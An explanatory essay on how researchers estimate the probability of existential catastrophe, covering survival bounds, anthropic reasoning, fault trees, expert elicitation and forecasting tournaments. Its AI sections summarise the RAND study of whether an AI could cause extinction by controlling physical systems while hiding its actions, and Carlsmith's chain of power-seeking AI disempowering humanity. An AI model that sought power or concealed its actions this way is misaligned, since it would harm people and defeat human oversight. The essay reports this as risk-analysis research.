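An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 comes to about 0.7 per cent over a century, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.01 per cent. The last row could understate the risk to a single species, because the genus survived while most of its species died out. But the median hominin species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, depending on how researchers correct for gaps in the fossil record, so the risk to a single species was probably not much higher.

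These percentages are likelihoods, which give the probability of the evidence if a certain rate is true. The probability that the rate is true also depends on what someone believed beforehand. Someone who initially considered rates of 1 in 87,000 and one in a million equally plausible should still give the higher rate a probability of 11 per cent after learning that humanity has lasted 200,000 years. If they had compared 1 in 14,000 with one in a million instead, they could disregard the higher rate.

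The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. For nearly all of those 200,000 years, nobody could have built a nuclear weapon or engineered a virus, so humanity's survival is no evidence about either risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war in 1962 and assume that such a war would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. Even his lower figure, one in three, puts the extinction risk for that year at about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound. They conclude that humanity probably faces more danger from its own activities than from nature, though they admit that this part of the argument is much more speculative.

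The bound can still be useful when modern life makes a natural hazard worse. If natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, then air travel, large cities and other modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the tightest bound is right.

The bound does not cover lock-in or unrecovered collapse, because people survive both. For most of the past 200,000 years there was no civilisation to collapse, and no ruler could have controlled the whole world.

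### The anthropic shadow

No one can look back on an event that killed everyone. Researchers use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that would have left no observers, and many think this shadow makes the past look safer than it was. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a simple model in which a catastrophe has probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q.

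If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50 per cent chance of a huge eruption (P), and people had a 10 per cent chance of surviving one (Q), an eruption would strike 500 planets and leave survivors on 50. People would then be alive on 550 planets, and geologists would find traces of an eruption on only 50 of those, or 9 per cent. Geologists who took that figure as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

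Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test whether this effect undermines their bound. They assume that early humans had to take a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. In their simplest model, this step has a constant chance of happening each year, and correcting for the shadow raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. If extinction usually came within a thousand years, the few populations that survived to study their past would have taken the step unusually quickly and would find a record of about a thousand years. So a record of 200,000 years is still good evidence against such a high extinction rate.

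The correction could be much larger if the step took a fixed time. If science could not appear in less than 200,000 years, every species that dated its own fossils would find a record at least that long, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so development doesn't seem to take a fixed time.

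They also compare the bound with evidence that the shadow affects less. Mammal species have gone extinct at rates of up to about 1.8 per million years, well within the bound. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. But one estimate puts volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, close to the loosest bound. Such eruptions need not threaten extinction, however. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago.

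In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) use the date of Earth's formation, rather than the record of survival, to estimate how often catastrophes destroy whole planets. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because planets that formed later would often be destroyed before anyone evolved. Because Earth formed relatively late, they calculate with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

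Other writers, including Thomas (2024) in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, deny that the shadow biases estimates at all. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, compares survival to seeing a blue sky in a world where catastrophes can permanently change the sky's colour. People who still see a blue sky after a million years will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than people elsewhere. But once they know which catastrophes happened, the colour of the sky gives them no further information about the risk. According to the post, the same is true of survival.

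The disagreement is easier to see with two hypotheses about the eruption, one giving it a 50 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent. As before, one population in ten survives it. Geologists then find that no eruption has happened:

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 50% | Probability if the chance is 10% | Support for the lower chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exist and there was no eruption | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 to 1 |
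| People exist | 0.55 | 0.91 | 1.65 to 1 |
| There was no eruption, given that people exist | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.09 to 1 |

Someone who counts her own existence as evidence can use the first row, where the quiet past is a good reason to prefer the lower chance, but someone who thinks she must take her existence for granted can use only the last row, where the quiet past hardly matters.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, explain that treating existence as evidence tends to favour theories on which the universe contains a great many observers, because such theories give any particular person more chances to exist. This reasoning can seem presumptuous, since it means strongly favouring those theories before any astronomical observation. The dispute over whether to reason this way matters most for hazards that would leave almost nobody alive, and very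 little for those that people usually survive.

The doomsday argument also starts from the observer's own position. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that you initially consider both equally likely. If you treat yourself as a random draw from all of them, you are certain to be among the first 200 billion in the small population but have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of it in the large one. Since you are among them, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the small population to 99.9 per cent. Published versions reach very different results. The astrophysicist Richard Gott put the chance that humanity would end within 5,100 years below 2.5 per cent, whereas Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, put the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent a century. *Against Self-Location* (2024) questions whether reason requires anyone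 to treat herself as a random draw, and Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, says that the original argument has a "crucial flaw". Even if the method is sound, other evidence should usually outweigh it. Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman, raised in a prison cell, who knows only that she was born in Wales. She should raise her probability that Wales has more people than the United States from 50 to 75 per cent, but should abandon that conclusion if she sees census figures.

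### Extrapolating from smaller events

When a hazard has occurred before, analysts can estimate its annual probability by dividing the number of past events by the number of years on record. Researchers have done this for hazards such as asteroid impacts, eruptions and solar storms. The method is unreliable for rare events. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting Earth each year, there is a 67 per cent chance that a century of records will contain no impact. The catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo recommends counting near misses as well, since the number of asteroids that pass close to Earth helps analysts estimate how often one might hit it.

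Extrapolating a trend is riskier still. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) extends the recent five-year fall in the number of young children relative to adults of childbearing age, and concludes that humanity will die out by 2394. This requires the trend to last for 369 years, and people who have large families would have to start having fewer children like everyone else. If they didn't, their descendants would make up a growing share of the population.

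When no extreme event has happened, analysts often assume that large and small events follow the same statistical pattern. A common choice is a power law. If x is at least 1,000 deaths, for example:

P(an attack kills at least x people, given that it kills at least 1,000) = (x ÷ 1,000)^(−α)

The exponent α controls how quickly larger attacks become rarer. Two invented values give very different answers:

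| Exponent α | Chance of at least 10,000 deaths | Chance of at least 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 8 million |

With ten past attacks, an analyst would expect about three to have killed more than 10,000 people in the first case and one in the second. She could easily mistake one case for the other, even though the chance of an attack killing everyone differs between them by a factor of nearly 3,000. The record also cannot show that the pattern continues up to 8 billion deaths. There might be a limit to how many people an attack can reach, or a new weapon might make the largest attacks much more likely than before.

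*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) used a power law to model deaths from biological attacks. It described this and its other estimates as initial guesses or rough orders of magnitude. The probability of a very severe solar storm is also hard to estimate, even though the data are better. After comparing his estimate with another researcher's, the geophysicist Jeffrey Love concluded that the probability of such a storm was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

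### Chains and fault trees

An unprecedented disaster may be the last step in a sequence of more ordinary events. An analyst can then estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of the successive steps, as with the three layers of defence against extinction. The engineer Martin Hellman treated nuclear war as the end of a sequence of four events, starting with the kind of incident that could lead to another Cuban Missile Crisis.

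Multiplication also compounds disagreements. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of a pandemic from research that makes influenza viruses more transmissible. They modeled a chain of events in which a laboratory worker catches the virus and a containment failure then lets it spread. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such research, used the same model. Beard and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. A disagreement by a factor of about 3,000 on each of two steps is enough to produce a gap that large.

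One source of disagreement was how to use old accident records. Fouchier pointed out that laboratories had become safer since many of those accidents. The chain doesn't settle who is right, but critics can use it to see which steps to examine. Better accident data could reduce the disagreement.

A fault tree extends this method to disasters with several possible causes. The analyst puts the disaster at the top and works backwards to the failures that could produce it. An "and" gate means that all the failures below it must happen, and an "or" gate means that any one of them is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees for estimating catastrophic failure to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. That study also used event trees, which start with an initial failure and work forwards to its possible outcomes.

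Here is a small fault tree for an accidental nuclear launch, with invented figures for one year. A false alarm can come from a satellite (10 per cent) or from radar (5 per cent). Officers must then fail to recognise it as false (1 per cent), and the country's leader must order a launch (10 per cent). If all of these are independent:

P(false alarm) = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%  
P(launch) = 0.145 × 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.015%

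The tree shows that removing the radar alarms would cut the risk by about a third, while halving the officers' error rate would cut it by half. This comparison may be more useful than the final risk estimate.

Independence is a dangerous assumption, however. Suppose that one year in ten brings an international crisis. In crisis years, officers miss 10 per cent of false alarms and the leader would order a launch 55 per cent of the time. In ordinary years, officers miss almost none and the leader would launch 5 per cent of the time. The averages are still 1 and 10 per cent, but the yearly risk becomes:

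0.1 × (0.145 × 0.10 × 0.55) ≈ 0.08%

That is more than five times the first answer, because the same crisis weakens both safeguards. A Bayesian network can represent this shared cause directly. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes, so "crisis" could affect both the officers and the leader. The analyst can also update the whole network when new evidence arrives. But she has to fill in many more probabilities, and where data are scarce the result may depend heavily on her initial guesses.

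### When the analysis is wrong

All of these methods give the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

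P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance that a paper is seriously flawed is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals, and many flawed papers would still never be retracted. Ord and colleagues divide errors into three kinds. The calculation may be wrong, as when confusion between imperial and metric units destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999. The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb ignored a reaction involving lithium-7 and got 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The background theory may also be inadequate, as it was when Lord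 Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might create something that destroys the Earth. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk from "strange matter" below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had ignored the anthropic shadow. Someone persuaded by Thomas might deny that this was a flaw, but would have to admit that experts disagree about whether the original argument was sound.

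The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues agree is the hardest part to estimate. In their example, the answer ranges widely with this one number:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

A sensible choice is the probability the analyst would have assigned without the argument. That probability would be extremely low for dropping a pencil, since nobody has suggested how doing so could destroy the world. It is much less clear for an experiment at energies that no laboratory has reached before.

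A mistake could make an estimate of 10 per cent too high as easily as too low, and a small chance of error would barely change it. But when an estimate is one in a billion, the true probability can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. Ord and colleagues also apply this argument to their own correction. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that readers should ignore it, the estimate would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

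Analysts can reduce the danger of relying on one flawed safety argument by finding others that don't depend on it. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments about tiny black holes. The first was that they would evaporate. The second was that any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have revealed any danger. The third was that even stable, neutral black holes would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain dense stars. Having all three is much safer than having one, though the benefit is smaller if they share a mistaken theory.

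The same reasoning applies to the survival bound. Its one in a million likelihood depends on a constant hazard rate, and the chance that this assumption is badly wrong is surely higher than one in a million. The mammal and hominin records help because they come from other species, so an error about early *Homo sapiens* would not affect them.

### Comparing the methods

In their review of published claims, Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles what is unknown), accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how much it helps with policy and communication).

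| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as doomsday | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
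| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by reliability | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal, so this comparison of methods is itself expert judgement. The highest-rated method is to apply a model that scientists already use, such as a climate model or a simulation of influenza, to extreme cases. But scientists rarely build these models to study catastrophes, and when a model predicts one, it can be hard to tell whether the danger is real or the model has failed.

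In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum points out that the methods that give good results are mostly hard to use. He thinks there are "no shortcuts to good risk analysis". Beard and colleagues accept this trade-off but reply in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020) that researchers could easily improve both the quality of their results and the ease of getting them. Their review had found that people in the field often repeat poor estimates when better ones exist.

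Baum's other criticism is that most of the claims in the review omit the chance of passing a minimum severity. This applies to even the best of these methods. He proposes that analysts estimate a probability distribution for an event's severity, then calculate how much of it lies beyond the threshold. In the power-law example, lowering the threshold from all of humanity to a tenth of it makes passing it about three times as likely if α is 0.5, and ten times as likely if α is 1. The forum commentary on Baum's paper suggests a second distribution for the threshold itself. If a war has a 30 per cent chance of killing at least half of humanity and a 5 per cent chance of killing at least nine tenths, and the threshold for civilisation's collapse is equally likely to be either share, the chance of collapse is 17.5 per cent, the average of the two.

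Beard and colleagues argue that "existential catastrophe" can be both a normative and a non-normative term. Research on famine and recovery can improve both distributions, but it cannot establish whether the collapse of civilisation is bad enough to be classed with extinction.

### Recent work on AI

Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on opinion. Some researchers have since tried to adapt the methods that engineers use to assess the risks of reactors and aircraft. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) guides assessors through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessors trace paths from these features to possible harms, record their assumptions, and place each risk in a band. The result is a report card with aggregated estimates.

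In 2025, a team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI that was trying to kill everyone could succeed. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that there was no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested this against nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but that extinction through pathogens or extremely powerful greenhouse gases was possible, though immensely difficult. The AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to win human help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep going without people. The team studied only feasibility and did not estimate the probability that such an AI will exist or make the attempt.

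Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, report that the field still has no agreed state of the art. Engineers can usually list the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has specified in advance. Bayesian networks could combine test results with records of real incidents, but experts would still have to supply many of the probabilities, and they often struggle to give well-calibrated figures.

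## What expert judgement and forecasts can show

Nearly every published probability of existential catastrophe depends at some point on elicitation, which means asking people for their probability judgements in a structured way. The answers range from almost 0% to almost 100%. To interpret them, a reader needs to know who answered, what event they had in mind, and whether anyone could ever check the answers.

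### Estimates for all hazards

In July 2008, people attending a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire. They guessed the chance that, before 2100, each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median of 19 per cent for human extinction from any cause. The highest medians for extinction from a single hazard were 5 per cent each, for superintelligent AI and for weapons built with molecular nanotechnology.

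Sandberg and Bostrom recommend taking these results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they suspected several biases, including the tendency to give higher numbers when a question lists the possibilities separately. The median estimate for a natural pandemic that would kill at least a million people was 60 per cent. COVID-19 has since done so, if its origin was natural, but this does not test the median estimate of 0.05 per cent for a natural pandemic that would kill everyone.

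Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are one person's judgement. He put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. His estimates for single hazards included 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get more careful answers by holding a competition, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away. Participants refined their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money for persuading others. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the medians for all hazards together, and a later post by FRI and Rose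 Hadshar gives those for AI:

| Event before 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 1% | 6% |
| More than 10% die within five years because of AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 remain because of AI | 0.38% | 3% |

FRI called the first event a catastrophe and the second extinction. Its definition of extinction is slightly broader than the ordinary one. If the Toba eruption really left only about a thousand breeding pairs, it might have counted as extinction under this definition, although humanity recovered.

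Few people changed their minds after months of argument. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. A reader of FRI's announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

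Another reader pointed out a more worrying result from a separate FRI survey of the public, in which people who gave odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An FRI employee replied that experts with settled views and superforecasters used to small numbers would probably be less affected. That is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it, and even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

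### Surveys about AI and "p(doom)"

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, giving different questions to different people. Some were asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers, so news reports of what AI researchers think can differ threefold depending on which average they use.

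That question had no deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives a mean of 14.4 per cent for a version limited to the next hundred years. A third version, limited to catastrophes resulting from human inability to control AI, had a median of 10 per cent. This is a narrower event than the one in the first question, so it can't be more probable. It seems more likely that the wording brought a particular story to mind than that the people who received this version happened to be more worried.

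Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the first question and gave a mean of 50.5 per cent, far higher than the researchers' answer. The audience members had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers, so nobody can tell how much of the difference reflects a change of opinion.

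Individuals' estimates often circulate as "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say that the term typically means the probability of human extinction this century, but they also describe a version that assumes transformative AI arrives. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50 per cent chance this century, and extinction a 20 per cent chance if it arrives, could report 10 per cent under the first definition and 20 per cent under the second. Grey and Segerie warn that the meaning of "doom" varies too. But differences in definition can't explain every gap between estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99 per cent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, at less than 1 per cent.

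### Which figures can be compared

The table below adds three estimates to those above. One is the combined forecast of users of the forecasting website Metaculus, which FRI recorded in 2023. Such forecasts change as users revise them. Another is from Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The third is from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which followed up the tournament by bringing together people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical.

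| Estimate | Cause | Event | Horizon | Result | Account of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Any | Extinction | 2100 | 19% | Extinction |
| Ord, 2020 | Any | Loss of humanity's long-term potential | 100 years | 1 in 6 | Lost potential |
| Tournament, 2022 | Any | Fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 1% and 6% | Extinction, nearly |
| Tournament, 2022 | Any | Over 10% die in five years | 2100 | 9% and 20% | None (global catastrophe) |
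| Tournament, 2022 | AI | Fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% and 3% | Extinction, nearly |
| Metaculus, 2023 | AI | Extinction | 2100 | 1.9% | Extinction |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% (median) | Extinction or lost potential |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | AI | Catastrophic disempowerment | 2070 | 5% | Lost potential or value |
| Follow-up study, 2023 | AI | Extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | 0.12% and 20% | Extinction or unrecovered collapse |

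The safest comparisons are between groups that answered the same question, such as the tournament's superforecasters and experts. The conference's 19 per cent can also be compared with the tournament's 1 and 6 per cent, because all three figures concern nearly the same event by the same date. Ord's 1 in 6 does not contradict the superforecasters' 1 per cent, since he included futures in which people survive and looked twenty years further ahead.

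Equal estimates can also mislead, because they may refer to different outcomes and dates. The median estimate at the 2008 conference was 5 per cent for human extinction through AI by 2100. Carlsmith's total was also 5 per cent, but for a loss of human power by 2070 that people might survive. The AI Impacts median was 5 per cent for either outcome at any time.

Differences in definition cannot explain some disagreements. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord's wider definition includes a permanent collapse after a nuclear war, which should have raised his figure for nuclear war.

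No question in the table covers how good the future will be if humanity survives, and only the broader ones could include a permanent dictatorship. FRI has begun to ask about events that might lead to one. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. People will be able to check this forecast, though it is only evidence about whether a lock-in will begin and not about whether it would be permanent.

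### Multiplying judgements together

Instead of asking for one number, Carlsmith divided his question into six steps. They concern AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their situation, and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
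| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, doing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

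By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. As with the estimates for laboratory pandemics, disagreements about each step compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures raises the total to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 per cent. A long chain can also lower the total, because people seldom give any step a probability as high as 98 per cent. Someone who gives 80 per cent to every step gets 33 per cent from a chain of five and 11 per cent from a chain of ten, even if both chains describe the same event. Listing separate hazards can have the opposite effect.

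Forecasters can also easily forget what the earlier steps imply. To estimate the fourth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which safe AI systems are hard to build and companies badly want to deploy AI. If she pictures today's world instead, her estimate will probably be too low. Each chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, so his total doesn't include all the risk from AI.

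Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when the steps are very uncertain. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the true probability of each of four steps is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent. Each averages 50 per cent, so she calculates:

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

But if her uncertainties about the steps are independent, there is an 11 in 16 chance that the true overall probability is below 1 per cent. The average is as high as 6 per cent mainly because of a 1 in 16 chance that all four steps are likely, which would make the catastrophe 66 per cent probable. Bates applied similar reasoning to AI, reached a best estimate of 1.6 per cent, and concluded that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent.

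This describes the forecaster's uncertainty well, but it doesn't make her 6 per cent wrong. That is still the average over everything she thinks possible, which is the figure an expected-value calculation needs. The result also depends on the four steps being independent. If a shared cause makes them either all likely or all unlikely, the average rises to 33 per cent.

### What anyone can score

Forecasters normally earn trust through their record. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a probability of 10 per cent to an event that didn't happen scores 0.01.

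A forecast of extinction cannot be scored if it comes true, because nobody will be alive to do it. If humanity survives to 2100, the forecasts can be scored, but the result will be weak evidence of which group forecast better. The superforecasters' estimate implies a 99 per cent chance of survival and the experts' implies 94 per cent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05 to 1.

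FRI tried a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The best predictors gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction through AI, compared with 3 per cent for the whole group, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may reflect familiarity more than insight.

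Questions about the near future offer a more direct test. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposed tournaments that keep strict scoring for short-term forecasts while testing new methods for long-term ones. FRI reported the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), after events had settled 38 of the 172 questions.

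Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts put it at 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI results, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

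Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They easily beat a sample of the educated public, but as individuals they didn't beat a simple rule that extended current trends. Forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk, so the record so far gives no reason to trust the low estimates over the high ones, or the reverse.

### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

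The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such estimates at all, though they don't object to forecasting as research. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number can't serve as one unless something supports it.

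Past cases could support an estimate of the probability of extinction through AI. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no past case similar enough to extinction through AI. The Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animal species provide little evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A reliable theory could also support an estimate, as physics does for asteroids, but no such theory covers technological progress and government.

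The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind, but still find its forecasts hopelessly scattered. The 75th-percentile AI expert put the probability of extinction through AI at 12 per cent, at least a hundred times the estimate of the 25th-percentile superforecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons and found the same speculation that anyone might offer.

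They add that a good record isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores who is better.

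That figure depends heavily on the setup, because very few of the questions concern rare events. A test using only rare events would be much quicker. If a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, her estimates are probably too high, since this would happen only 5 per cent of the time if she were right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Such a test could expose a general habit of overestimating small risks. But a forecaster who avoids this habit for earthquakes and coups might still overestimate the risks from AI, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger objection.

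Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors in estimating the risk are overestimates. People who believe AI is powerful are more likely to study it, people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting, and some scoring rules set an unlimited penalty for a forecast of zero if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons for underestimation, arguing that those who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. That principle concerns who must justify a policy, and accepting it does not make the risk any smaller.

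A reader commenting below the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if it were high. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, though a less precise one than 0.1 per cent.

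Another reader raised a difficulty that better forecasters would not remove. An analyst can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one. But it is hard to say what "no effort to reduce the risk" would mean for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions.

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them. The tournament's results support this preference, because its AI forecasts were poor and anyone could see that within three years.

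### Facts, concepts or outlook

If superforecasters expected faster AI progress, their estimates of AI risk would rise several times over, but most of their disagreement with AI experts would remain. FRI tested this after the tournament by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

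Rosenberg and colleagues looked further into the causes of the disagreement in April and May 2023. They recruited eleven concerned participants, all experts, and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Some of those who changed their forecasts gave reasons unrelated to the discussions, such as the public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

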